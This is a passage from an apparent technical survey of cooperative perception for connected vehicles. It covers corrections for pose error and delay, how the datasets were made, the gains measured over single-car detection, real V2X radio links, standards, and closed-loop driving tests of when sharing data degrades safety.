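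Pose errors can also make compensation for delay less accurate. If the pose error changes by half a metre between two messages 0.1 seconds apart, a parked car appears to move at 5 metres per second. A receiver that estimates motion from these positions and extrapolates by 0.3 seconds will misplace the parked car by another 1.5 metres.

In *CoAnchor*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the combination on V2V4Real by running CoAlign before TraF-Align, which compensates for delay by following the paths of moving objects. The table gives AP@0.7 for the original recordings and after the team added both delay and noise.

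| Method | Nothing added | 200 ms, 0.6 m and 0.6° added |
|---|---|---|
| Ego car alone | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| CoAlign | 43.0 | 33.2 |
| TraF-Align | 52.3 | 35.1 |
| CoAlign, then TraF-Align | 44.9 | 37.7 |
| CoST | 50.0 | 32.0 |
| CoAnchor | 50.6 | 44.1 |

With both errors added, the combination scored higher than either repair alone but lower than a car that used no data from its peers. In the original recordings, which had no added delay, adding CoAlign lowered TraF-Align's score by more than 7 points, so stale boxes cannot fully explain the drop. Li and colleagues attribute it to inaccurate boxes and wrong matches. In one scene they examined, a single mismatched pair caused most of the error. On the simulated OPV2V data, however, the combination scored 81.2 with both errors added, compared with 78.6 for the ego car alone.

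Their own system, CoAnchor, links the two repairs. The ego car keeps a short history of its boxes and compares the peer's late boxes with its own from the same past moment, so both sets describe the same traffic. It pairs objects across the two sets that lie close together, move at similar velocities and have similar surroundings. Then it finds the shift and rotation that best align the paired objects' recent paths.

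Next, the ego car moves the peer's objects forward to the present at constant velocity and checks them against what it detects now. For each pair, it adds up the current disagreement and the disagreement over the recent past to get a residual r, and updates the weight of the pair:

q_new = q₀ exp(−λr).

Here q₀ is the pair's original weight and λ sets how strongly the system penalizes disagreement. With λ at 0.5, a pair with a residual of 0.4 keeps 82% of its weight and one with a residual of 6 keeps 5%. The ego car then repeats the pose correction with the new weights. A wrong pair that happened to fit at one moment is likely to drift apart later, which reveals the mismatch.

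Comparing histories improved accuracy more than this feedback did. On OPV2V with both errors added, removing the history from the matching step lowered AP@0.7 from 88.0 to 81.6, while removing the feedback lowered it to 86.7. With one round of feedback, CoAnchor takes 52 milliseconds per frame, less than half as long as TraF-Align.

The ego car cannot check the pedestrian behind the van in this way, so CoAnchor keeps that report and predicts the pedestrian's current position from it unchecked, using the corrected pose. The team also acknowledges that constant velocity is a rough assumption for longer delays. If a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the predicted position is 0.3 metres too far ahead after 300 milliseconds and almost 0.9 metres after 500, which is enough for the detection to fail at AP@0.7.

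Even with this repair, the errors removed most of the benefit of sharing. On V2V4Real, they cut CoAnchor's lead over its own single-car detector, which scored 40.4, from 10.1 points to 3.6.

### Sending both features and boxes

Another approach is to send two kinds of message so that one can compensate for the other's weaknesses. In *mmCooper* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2025), a peer sends finished boxes where its confidence is high, features where it is moderate, and nothing where it is low. When the ego car merges features, it also looks at the cells around each location in case the peer's data is slightly out of place. It then uses the merged features to discard poor boxes and shift the rest. The table shows AP@0.7 on DAIR-V2X with added position errors or delays.

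| Method | No added error | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| When2com | 39.5 | 36.6 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 33.7 |
| V2X-ViT | 46.1 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| DiscoNet | 46.9 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 41.6 |
| Where2comm | 52.3 | 49.3 | 47.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| mmCooper | 56.1 | 51.5 | 47.7 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

In Liu and colleagues' results, When2com performs worse than no sharing even without added position error, although they write that this happens once the error exceeds 0.2 metres. A position error of 0.4 metres makes V2X-ViT perform worse than no sharing, and a delay of 400 milliseconds does the same to DiscoNet. Position errors of 0.4 metres also reduced mmCooper's gain over no sharing from 12.5 points to 4.1.

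Doubling the delay from 200 to 400 milliseconds barely reduced mmCooper's performance. A plausible reason is that a car moving at 15 metres per second is already 3 metres out of place after 200 milliseconds, so its box is wrong at both delays, while parked cars are unaffected.

*CoRA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two parallel branches. Chen and colleagues argue that a pose error can corrupt merged features beyond repair, whereas a misplaced box is still intact and only has to be moved. In the feature branch, the ego car compares its peers' confidence maps and requests each cell's features from only the peer that can add the most there, so the amount of data stays nearly constant as the number of peers grows. In the other branch, a network compares the peers' detections with the ego car's and predicts how far to shift the peers' boxes in each cell. The ego car combines the boxes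 from both branches and removes duplicates.

On DAIR-V2X, the second branch made almost no difference when poses were accurate, and CoRA scored 63.6 AP@0.7 with or without it. With pose errors of 0.4 metres and 0.4 degrees, the branch raised the score from 53.7 to 58.6. A lone car scored 44.6. The abstract reports an improvement of about 19% "under extreme scenarios", but in the detailed results this is CoRA's gain over a lone car when poses are accurate.

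CoRA did worse on OPV2V, where its AP@0.7 fell from 86.6 to 65.4 with pose errors of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees, below the 68.5 that the car scored alone. It still beat CoAlign, which scored 48.5 in this test. In its own paper, CoAlign scored 86.8 on the same dataset with the same amount of noise, after training on noisy poses. Training differences like this could explain much of the gap, so the ranking of the two systems remains uncertain. When Chen and colleagues added a delay of 300 milliseconds to the pose errors, CoRA's score dropped to 36.5, about half the lone car's score.

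## Measured gains in tests and use on public roads

Judging whether sharing is worthwhile requires comparing it with the same agent working alone, but most of the tests so far compared one way of sharing with another. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (Zhao, Tang and Zhang, 2026) collects comparisons with a lone agent for three datasets. Sharing raised AP@0.5 from 88.4 to 94.8 in simulated traffic (V2X-Sim) and from 68.5 to 75.6 for cars at real intersections (DAIR-V2X). On V2X-Real, which also uses real recordings, the mean over vehicles, pedestrians and trucks rose from 21.2 to 35.8 in results that the dataset's makers published.

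These gains of 6.4, 7.1 and 14.6 points are averages over what the recordings contain, so they depend on how researchers made the recordings and what they labelled.

### How researchers made the main datasets

OPV2V and V2X-Sim come from CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies exact positions and labels automatically. Researchers recorded the other datasets in the table on real roads, using sensors on cars and, in most cases, on poles. Most of the figures come from compilations in *SimBEV2X* (Mehr, Gohari and colleagues, 2026) and *UrbanIng-V2X* (Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues, 2025).

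| Dataset | Type | Agents in a scene | Place | Labelled boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | Simulated | 2 to 7 cars | Simulated towns | 233,000 |
| V2X-Sim | Simulated | 2 to 5 cars and a roadside unit | Simulated towns | 27,000 |
| DAIR-V2X | Real | 1 car and 1 roadside unit | 28 intersections in Beijing | 464,000 |
| V2V4Real | Real | 2 cars | Roads in Ohio | 240,000 |
| V2X-Real | Real | 2 cars and 2 roadside units | 1 intersection in the US | 1.2 million |
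| UrbanIng-V2X | Real | 2 cars and 2 or 3 sensor poles | 3 intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany | 712,000 |

V2V4Real has the most varied roads of the real-world datasets. *V2V4Real* (2023) reports 410 km of driving, and *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists intersections, city streets, straight highway and a highway entrance ramp.

DAIR-V2X and V2V4Real have only two agents, so the ego agent has only one possible peer. Researchers therefore cannot use them to test how well a network chooses among peers, or whether several honest peers can outweigh a faulty one. Li and Pei (2024), in *Multi-V2X*, add that earlier datasets neglected the penetration rate, which is the share of vehicles equipped to take part. They therefore simulated towns with different rates.

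Cooperation in the real recordings is also partly staged. The Ingolstadt team had its cars drive coordinated scenarios, which kept a useful partner nearby. The published dataset contains 34 scenes of 20 seconds each, about 11 minutes in total, chosen from about eight hours of recordings.

### One comparison of all the fusion types

Few recent papers compare no sharing with all three kinds of fusion under the same conditions. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues did so at an intersection their networks had not seen in training. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did so in *V2U4Real* with real recordings from a car and a drone flying 50 metres above the ground. Both teams used LiDAR and the same basic detector design for every method. For intermediate fusion, the table gives the range of scores across five networks in the Ingolstadt intersection test and seven in the drone test.

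| What the agents share | Ingolstadt, mean AP@0.5 over four classes | Ingolstadt, vehicles only, AP@0.5 | Car and drone, vehicles, AP@0.5 | Car and drone, vehicles, AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3 | 40.9 | 27.5 | 12.8 |
| Raw points (early fusion) | 22.8 | 41.1 | 51.3 | 31.0 |
| Feature maps (intermediate fusion) | 22.5–25.5 | 45.8–47.6 | 42.0–56.7 | 22.4–36.6 |
| Boxes (late fusion) | 11.1 | 24.6 | 43.6 | 27.7 |

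In Ingolstadt, sharing boxes was clearly worse than sharing nothing, which Chandra Sekaran and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of matching the agents' object lists. In the drone test, sharing boxes added 16 points at the looser threshold and beat four of the seven feature-sharing networks at the stricter one.

Hu and colleagues treat sharing raw data (early fusion) as close to an upper bound, but the best feature-sharing network beat it in both tests. Part of that advantage may come from selection, because the best of five or seven networks was compared with a single version of early fusion. The lower ends of the ranges better indicate what an arbitrary feature-sharing network would achieve, and in the drone test they are about 9 points below early fusion.

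### Larger gains on hidden objects

An average over all objects can hide how much sharing helps the ego agent with objects it cannot see. Wan, Keen and Vinel (2026), in *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction*, therefore sorted the labelled objects by visibility. They used DAIR-V2X-Seq, a version of the Beijing recordings that tracks objects over time, and merged the bounding boxes from the car and the roadside unit after correcting their relative positions.

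The main measure was recall, the share of labelled objects that the system detects. The table gives recall and AP in percent, first for the car alone and then with sharing.

| Object | Recall, labelled fully invisible | Recall, fully visible | AP, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 52.3 → 91.0 | 67.7 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 65.9 |
| Cyclists | 41.5 → 88.1 | 53.5 → 68.0 | 42.7 → 51.6 |
| Pedestrians | 35.5 → 62.3 | 49.4 → 69.3 | 35.7 → 39.6 |

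For hidden cars, recall rose by almost 39 points, while AP for all cars rose by less than 4. The two measures are not directly comparable because only AP accounts for false detections, so some of the gain in recall may have come with more false detections. Wan and colleagues explain that AP cannot be split by visibility, because a false detection matches no real object and so has no visibility.

Working alone, the car also found more than half of the cars labelled fully invisible. Its LiDAR evidently received some signal from some of the cars with that label, so these figures cover badly obstructed objects as well as completely hidden ones.

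Recall for fully visible cars fell by about 5 points. When two boxes overlap, the merging rule keeps the one with the higher confidence score, so a badly placed box from the roadside unit can replace a better one from the car. This would explain the drop, although the experiment did not test it.

Distance affects the gain in a similar way. With CoAlign, the best network overall in the drone test, AP@0.5 rose from 40.1 to 63.2 for vehicles within 50 metres and from 15.5 to 30.2 for those between 50 and 100 metres. The gain in points was larger at short range, but the score at long range almost doubled.

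On V2X-Sim, Zhao and colleagues found that removing the roadside unit while keeping the connected cars lowered the score by only 0.1 points overall and 1.2 points beyond 30 metres. About a quarter of the monitored area was visible only to the roadside unit, but that quarter contained just 5.8% of the area occupied by labelled objects. The simulated roads had so many connected cars that at least one of them could usually see the same objects as the roadside unit.

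### How labels and test rules change the gain

The size of a gain also depends on which objects count. In the drone test, Li and colleagues counted every object labelled in either the car's or the drone's data, and the car alone scored 27.5. The same type of detector scored 67.1 when they counted only objects labelled in the car's own data, over a somewhat different area. Including what the drone saw is reasonable, since the purpose is to find objects the car misses, but it makes the lone car look much worse than an ordinary single-car test would.

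In real recordings, an object that no agent saw usually has no label. If a van hides a pedestrian from both the car and the roadside unit, the system can get a perfect score without detecting the pedestrian. The Ingolstadt test also leaves out objects with fewer than five laser points from the selected agents combined. Real recordings can therefore be used to measure how well agents pool what they saw, but they reveal little about what remains hidden from the whole group.

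Test rules can shrink the measured gain. In their first test on V2X-Real, Zhao and colleagues merged all object types into one class and scored detections over a smaller area than the official rules require. Sharing then added only 1.6 points, compared with 14.6 in the published results. The merged class was mostly vehicles, so it gave little weight to pedestrians and trucks, and the smaller area left out distant objects. Their network had also trained on only part of the data, so the change of rules does not explain the whole difference.

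Training alone can shift scores by several points. When Zhao and colleagues retrained V2X-ViT for longer and with data from a denser LiDAR, it scored 40.3 under the official rules instead of the published 35.8. That 4.5-point improvement is nearly a third as large as the published gain from sharing. They did not retrain the single-car detector this way, so the retrained model's gain from sharing is unknown.

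The number of available peers also varies between parts of the same dataset. In one part of V2X-Real, 27% of frames had no peer within 70 metres of the ego car. In another, only 7 of 1,253 frames had no peer in range. Mean AP@0.5 there was 38.5 with one peer and 41.3 with two or more.

This variation can lead to wrong conclusions about where to build roadside units. In the first part, a roadside unit added 3.4 points in frames with no other connected car nearby and 0.2 points in the rest, a ratio of 17. But the two groups of frames came from different scenes, and objects in the first group were farther away. In the second part, the ratio was 3.3 overall and 1.7 in the only scene that had both kinds of frames. Zhao and colleagues write that no ratio in the second part exceeds four. This is true of their relative gains, but a more fully trained network gained 3.8 and 0.5 points in the two groups,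 a ratio of 7.6.

### From simulation to roads, and from one road to another

The methods score much lower on real recordings than in simulation. Li and colleagues compared CoPLOT, their point-based system, with nine others. One of these, V2X-ViT, reached an AP@0.7 of 88.3 on the simulated OPV2V dataset but only 31.1 on V2V4Real and 44.6 on DAIR-V2X, which are both real recordings. A high score in simulation is therefore a poor guide to the score on real data. The comparison does not directly test transfer, which would require training in simulation and testing on the road without retraining.

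The methods also ranked differently on simulated and real data. CoBEVT, a transformer that merges bird's-eye-view maps, came eighth of ten on the simulated OPV2V dataset but second on the real-world V2V4Real dataset. V2X-ViT fell from third to seventh. A team choosing between these two based on the simulated results would have picked the one that did worse on real data.

Some of the difficulty comes from timing. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that different agents' recordings in DAIR-V2X and V2V4Real are 30 to 50 milliseconds out of sync. A car at 15 metres per second moves 0.45 to 0.75 metres in that time, and a box shifted sideways by that distance can fail the overlap threshold for AP@0.7. In Ingolstadt, the sensors were closely synchronised, but the LiDARs still scanned the same object at slightly different moments, which could shift the recorded position of a car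 at 50 km/h by up to 0.7 metres.

Detection accuracy can fall even when a system moves to a new intersection in the same city. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues trained CoBEVT on recordings from all three Ingolstadt intersections and tested it on other recordings from the same places, with a mean AP@0.5 of 38.2. When they trained it on two intersections and tested it on the third, the average over the three combinations was 24.2, a loss of 14 points. At the unfamiliar intersection used for the fusion comparison, the best method gained only 7.2 points from sharing.

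Detection was weakest for pedestrians at that intersection. A single agent had an AP@0.5 of 0.7 for them. The best sharing method raised this to 4.6, but the system still missed most pedestrians or misplaced their boxes.

### The cost of a real radio link

Nearly all these tests assume that messages arrive complete and on time. For the CooperScene dataset, Wu and colleagues equipped three cars and a roadside unit with commercial cellular V2X radios and measured the links between them in traffic. They scored each method twice, once with unlimited bandwidth and once with the delays the measured links would cause. The table shows the results for an ego car with three peers.

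| Method | Data received per frame | Time to send it | Mean AP@0.5, unlimited link | Mean AP@0.5, measured link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 75 | 23 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.0 MB | 10 s | 74 | 52 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 81 | 56 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 73 | 61 |

ERMVP and CoSDH both select which features to send. CoSDH had the lowest score on an unlimited link and the highest on a real one. Its message of about 60 kB from a single peer took 298 milliseconds, a rate of 1.6 megabits per second. That is about a sixteenth of the 25 megabits per second that Wang and colleagues assumed for V2VNet in 2020. Adding peers could also lower the score. With only the roadside unit as a partner, V2VNet scored 33 on the measured link, 10 points more than with all three peers.

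The three cars scored between 18 and 24 alone, so V2VNet with three peers was no better than a single car. The other methods appear to have gained a great deal, though part of that gain probably comes from a weak baseline. V2X-ViT scored 52 with data that took ten seconds to arrive, and data that old can help with parked cars but hardly with moving ones. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues used a stronger detector that, without any sharing, reached 38 for three-dimensional boxes and 56 for boxes seen from above. The benefit of a real radio link could be much smaller when measured against that detector.

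In another experiment, the cars sent only the laser points inside the labelled boxes. This reduced the data enough to fit the link, but packet loss and delay still lowered accuracy.

### A physical test with a drone

The Who2com and When2com tests used simulated drones, as do most later drone datasets. For V2U4Real, Li and colleagues flew a real drone with a LiDAR alongside a car on urban, rural and campus roads, keeping the two within 100 metres of each other horizontally. They ran the detectors on the recordings afterwards, so the trial tested perception with physical sensors, but the detections did not affect how the car drove.

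The drone often detected objects better than the car did. On the combined labels, it scored 32.4 AP@0.5 for vehicles, 4.9 points more than the car, because fewer things blocked its view. It was worse at placing boxes around cyclists, since only a few of its laser pulses hit such a small object from that height. With CoAlign, the car and drone together reached 56.7, 29 points more than the car alone and 24 more than the drone alone. The main measure of tracking accuracy almost doubled, from 11.7 for the car alone to 22.1 for the two together.

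A drone is harder to align with a car than another car is. The drone's roll and pitch changed by up to 10 degrees between consecutive frames, compared with about 2 degrees for the car. Delay also removed much of the drone's benefit for some methods. When Li and colleagues delayed the drone's data by up to a second, late fusion fell from 43.6 to 28.1, barely above the 27.5 for the car alone, and early fusion fell from 51.3 to 30.9. CoAlign still scored 50.8, and V2X-ViT, which is trained to handle delays, stayed at 45.7.

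There is less evidence for ground robots. CoPeD, a real-world dataset collected by ground and aerial robots, includes forests and indoor settings, but its scenes contain little fast movement. According to Li and colleagues, it labels types of surface and object but has no three-dimensional boxes, so its results cannot be compared with the gains above.

### What vehicles exchange in late 2026

Collaborative perception is not yet in mass use. Boban, Bazzi and colleagues (2026), in *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility*, describe limited V2X deployments in several markets but none on a massive scale. Zhao and colleagues cite a measurement that about 6% of vehicles on a large road corridor were connected. If each car has an independent 6% chance of being equipped, there is a 46% chance that at least one of ten nearby cars could act as a peer, but only a 6% chance that the one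 car able to see a pedestrian behind a van is equipped.

Deployments so far have mainly used awareness messages, in which a vehicle broadcasts its own position and motion but no information about pedestrians or unconnected cars. The European standards body ETSI has since defined a collective perception message (TS 103 324), in which a vehicle or roadside unit also reports the objects its sensors have detected. Boban and colleagues regard this as a way to make V2X useful while few vehicles have it, because one equipped car can report many unequipped ones. In North America, SAE J3224 defines a similar message for sharing sensor data.

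Both standards describe objects by properties such as position, speed and size. Neither includes the feature maps exchanged in most of the research. Because V2X networks cannot carry raw sensor data, Boban and colleagues stress choosing which objects to report and how often. Exchanging feature maps would also require a common neural network or a translator.

The results for late fusion are therefore the closest guide to what the standard messages could achieve, and they are the least consistent in the comparison above. However, the tests used simple rules to merge the boxes, and a better rule could use the speeds and estimates of accuracy that the standard messages can also carry.

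Public programmes are mainly building the radio network. According to Zhao and colleagues, the US national V2X plan of 2024 lists about 200 million dollars in active grant-funded projects. The plan aims to equip a quarter of the intersections with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. An intersection can meet such a target by broadcasting the timing of its lights, even if it has no sensor to detect pedestrians. In Europe, a joint undertaking for network research has published a plan to move from 5G trials to working services along major transport corridors.

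Some test areas have roadside units with suitable sensors. The Beijing recordings come from a demonstration area for automated driving, and the Ingolstadt recordings come from a permanent test field. Both sites supplied data for research, which is different from providing a service that ordinary cars rely on.

### Certificates, misbehaviour reports and data quality

The certificates used for V2X signatures are short-lived, and a car switches between several to make it harder to track by its signature. Each certificate also specifies which kinds of message its holder may send, so an authority can allow a car to broadcast its position without allowing it to act as a roadside unit.

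Detecting false content is a separate task. ETSI TS 103 759 defines a misbehaviour report, which a vehicle can send to an authority with the suspicious messages. The authority can compare reports from several vehicles and exclude a sender, for example by refusing to issue it new certificates. This takes far longer than a braking decision, so the ego car still has to decide whether to trust a new message.

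Receivers rely largely on the sender's own assessment of its data. In a collective perception message, the sender can state how accurate each object's position and speed are and how certain it is that the object exists. It can also describe the area its sensors cover, which helps a receiver distinguish empty road from unobserved road. But if a sensor is badly calibrated, the reported error may be small when the actual error is large, and the receiver cannot detect this from the message alone.

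## When collaboration makes perception or driving worse

Measuring how a detection error affects a journey requires a closed-loop test, in which the detections steer a simulated or real vehicle. A recorded dataset is not enough, because the recording stays the same whatever the system detects. Evidence of harm is also scarce because, according to the survey *General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), researchers mostly publish successes and rarely document the conditions in which sharing lowers performance. Guo and colleagues looked for those conditions in 2025, first in simulated recordings and then in closed-loop driving.

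### Six kinds of error

The researchers ran detectors with and without the peers' data and compared both results with the correct boxes. They call an error "misleading" if sharing introduces a mistake where the ego agent alone was right, and "miscorrected" if sharing fails to fix a mistake the ego agent had already made. Either type can involve a missed, misplaced or invented object, as these examples from the scene with the parked van show.

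| Object | Sharing spoils a correct result | Sharing fails to repair an error |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | A car in plain view disappears from the merged list | The pedestrian behind the van is still missing |
| Misplaced | The van's box moves a metre sideways | The car at the junction is still a metre out of place |
| Invented | A new box appears on empty road | The reflection that the ego car took for a car is still there |

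A box counts as misplaced only if it overlaps the true box, with an IoU of at most 0.5. For a pedestrian in a box 0.6 metres wide, this means a sideways error of 0.2 to 0.6 metres. With a larger error, the boxes no longer touch and the pedestrian counts as missed.

The table shows the average number of errors per frame on OPV2V, added up from the published figures for each type.

| Method | LiDAR: spoiled | LiDAR: not repaired | AP@0.5 | Cameras: spoiled | Cameras: not repaired | AP@0.5 |
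|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| Late fusion | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| F-Cooper | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 0.49 |
| DiscoNet | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 0.51 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 0.60 |

In every row of the table, sharing more often failed to correct an error than it spoiled a correct result. It almost never caused the ego agent to miss an object it had detected correctly alone (at most 0.1 per frame), but F-Cooper with LiDAR misplaced about one object per frame that the ego agent alone had placed correctly.

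When all agents had the same type of sensor, sharing gave a higher average precision (AP) than working alone. When some had LiDAR and others had cameras, the group beat a lone LiDAR agent with some networks but not others. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested STAMP, their feature-translation system, on agents with different sensors and tasks. Even with translated features, one LiDAR agent did worse with its peers than alone, which they attribute to a weaker agent limiting a stronger one.

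### Driving with shared detections

Guo and colleagues ran the closed-loop tests in V2Xverse, a cooperative driving platform built on the CARLA simulator. The ego car collaborated with a roadside unit 12 metres ahead on the right, which the simulator replaced with a new one every five seconds as the car moved on. The researchers kept only routes that the driving software completed without a violation when it had perfect perception, so any later failure should come from perception.

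The main result is the driving score, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one vehicle scores 80 × 0.6 = 48. Guo and colleagues count only the distance covered before the first violation, then average over the routes.

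Each system was tested with normal communication, with delays of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and with pose errors of up to 0.6 metres along each axis and 0.6 degrees. The collision columns give the percentage of routes with a collision.

| System | Score, normal | Score, delay | Score, pose error | Collisions, normal | Collisions, delay | Collisions, pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego car alone | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
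| Early fusion | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 26.3 | 31.6 | 42.1 |
| Late fusion | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 | 26.3 | 36.8 | 31.6 |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 42.1 |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 | 26.3 | 42.1 | 26.3 |

With normal communication, all four systems beat the lone car. V2X-ViT had the highest score, but with delays it fell below the lone car. Pose errors also pushed F-Cooper and early fusion below the lone car. The delays are long but plausible, since CoSDH's messages took 0.9 seconds over real radios in the CooperScene tests. The four systems ran without fixes such as CoAlign or SyncNet, which might have prevented some of the losses.

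The researchers describe two of the collisions. In one, a distant car was approaching a junction. With normal communication, the ego car detected the other car and slowed down, but with delayed messages it failed to detect the other car and hit it. In the other collision, a pose error gave the wrong position for a pedestrian who had been hidden from view, and the ego car braked too late. The researchers classify this second case as a spoiled result, so the ego car's own detector had presumably found the pedestrian by then.

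### Misplaced objects and violations

To find out which errors matter most, Guo and colleagues counted the errors of each type in the last ten seconds of every run. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much one more error of each type changes the odds of a violation (a collision, leaving the road or not finishing the route).

With normal communication, the only errors with a statistically significant link to violations were misplaced objects that the ego car alone also had wrong (p = 0.047). Each one raised the odds of a violation by 1.9%, so ten more would raise them by about 21%. With pose errors, the significant type was misplaced objects that the ego car alone had right, and each one raised the odds by 16.9%. With delays, each error of this same type raised the odds by 13.7%, and missed and invented objects that sharing failed to correct had smaller effects.

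Misplaced objects therefore predicted violations in all three conditions, but they may not have caused them. The last ten seconds of a failed run are at the place of the crash, while those of a successful run are near the destination. A busy junction has more objects to misplace and more to hit, so misplaced objects and violations could both be more common there without one causing the other. The researchers also tested six error types in each of the three conditions, and about one of those 18 tests would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Five did, which suggests that some of the links are real, but the result for normal communication is the weakest of the five.

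### How much the collision rates can show

The paper starts with 32 routes and does not state how many remained after filtering, and its conclusion still refers to 32. Probably only 19 remained, because every collision rate in the table is 5, 6, 7 or 8 divided by 19, and no other number of routes up to 32 fits them all.

The scores for early fusion support this. Suppose the car completed 14 routes without a violation and hit a vehicle on the other five after an average of 21.7% of the distance. The average completion would then be 79.4% and the driving score 77.1, which match the published figures. On these assumptions, an early collision lowers a route's score from 100 to about 13, and so lowers the average over the 19 routes by 4.6 points. V2X-ViT's lead over the lone car corresponds to two fewer routes with a collision, and the drop in its score from delay corresponds to three more.

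Three routes are too few to rule out chance. In the interpretation most favorable to the finding, the delay added a collision on each of three routes and removed none. If the delay were equally likely to add or remove a collision, all three changes would go the same way a quarter of the time. Guo and colleagues write that they repeated their experiments, but do not report the range of results.

Delay and pose errors lowered the driving score in all eight cases. They raised the collision rate in six and left it unchanged in the other two. This overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison, but the cases all use the same routes, so they are not independent. The study is good evidence that communication errors can cancel the benefit of sharing, but not that V2X-ViT is more sensitive to delay than F-Cooper.

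### Other driving tests

*CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026), a larger test on the same platform, found a different result on whether sharing helps even when communication is perfect. It covered 85 combinations of routes and traffic scenarios, with the roadside unit again 12 metres ahead.

| System | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per km | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 55.8 | 3.99 | 11.54 |
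| Early fusion | 56.7 | 3.88 | 12.25 |
| Late fusion | 63.2 | 2.85 | 8.15 |
| F-Cooper | 50.8 | 6.40 | 9.59 |
| V2X-ViT | 52.0 | 7.91 | 6.57 |

F-Cooper and V2X-ViT, which both beat the lone car in the earlier study, scored below it here. V2X-ViT hit far fewer vehicles than the lone car but twice as many pedestrians. Li and colleagues ran each method once, and their confidence intervals for other comparisons extend 7 or 8 points either way, so these deficits of 4 or 5 points could be due to chance. They also kept routes on which the driving software might have failed even with perfect perception, which makes the effect of sharing harder to see. TCP, a different driving system that uses no shared data, scored 66.7, more than any method in the table, so the choice of driving software can matter more than whether the car shares data.

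*MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found more favourable results overall in 225 simulated scenarios based on crash types and real recordings. Systems with several cooperating vehicles generally drove better than single-vehicle ones, but when sharing improved perception, planning did not always improve. Letting vehicles negotiate their manoeuvres usually improved driving but made it worse in dense and complex traffic.

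*CooperDrive* (2026) tested real cars that exchanged lists of detected objects at blind intersections, and the receiving car could plan for hazards before its own sensors detected them. The test focused on situations where sharing should help, as did the simulations in *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026), which added extra occluded junctions and unpredictable pedestrians. Such tests can show that sharing prevents collisions at blind spots, but not how often it causes problems in ordinary traffic.

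### Why average precision can rise while safety falls

Average precision (AP) gives every labelled object of a class the same weight. Suppose a car working alone detects 60 of 100 pedestrians, including one 12 metres ahead in its lane. With sharing, it detects 75 but misses the one in its lane. AP will probably rise because the car detects 15 more pedestrians overall, even if all the newly detected ones are on distant pavements.

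A method can also have a high AP and still report invented objects. In the tests on recorded data with LiDAR, late fusion and V2X-ViT both had an AP of 0.96, but late fusion added 1.1 invented objects per frame that the ego agent alone had not reported, compared with 0.2 for V2X-ViT. A false box does not lower AP if its confidence is below that of every correct box, but the car may still brake for it if the driving software accepts low-confidence boxes.

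IoU does not capture the direction of a position error, which matters when driving. If a car ahead is 5 metres long, a box one metre too close and a box one metre too far away both have an IoU of 0.67, but only the second makes the ego vehicle overestimate how much room it has to stop. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) therefore scores shared detections from the ego vehicle's viewpoint, checking for boxes that place an obstacle too far away or leave the side facing the ego vehicle partly uncovered.

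Averages over many frames also hide short failures. If a system misses a pedestrian for one second in a recording of several minutes, AP barely changes, but that second may be when the car needs to brake. *You Share Beliefs, I Adapt* averages AP over scenarios instead of pooling all objects, because sharing makes no difference in some scenes and is essential in others. Small errors that persist can matter too. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) deliberately shifted a vehicle by at most half a metre per frame, and the tracking and prediction software mistook the shifts for a lane change.

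Even a correct detection helps only if the driving software responds to it. Many planners learn by imitating an expert driver, so Li and colleagues examined when the expert braked in the V2Xverse training data. The cause was visible to the ego car in 97.7% of the 7,158 braking events. The expert never braked for something ahead that was visible only to the roadside unit. A planner trained on this data therefore has no examples of braking in the situation where sharing is most useful.

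In one study, adding roadside data to a planner reduced its average position error on recorded drives by 0.026 metres, but also made it 4.8 percentage points less likely to slow down when the expert braked. In closed-loop driving, a planner trained with roadside features scored 6.7 points lower than one trained without them, although their training schedules also differed.

### Keeping the ego car's own result

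Guo and colleagues argue that a cooperative system should never perform worse than the ego vehicle's own perception. Ordinary feature fusion cannot guarantee this, because the ego vehicle no longer has a separate result after its features are merged with those of other vehicles.

A simple solution is to run the detector a second time on only the car's own data and use that result when the messages are unreliable. This takes extra computing time, and whenever the car switches, it can no longer detect objects its own sensors can't see, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The car also has to detect that the messages are unreliable. It can calculate a message's age from the timestamp if the clocks are synchronized, but there may be no similar check for a pose error.

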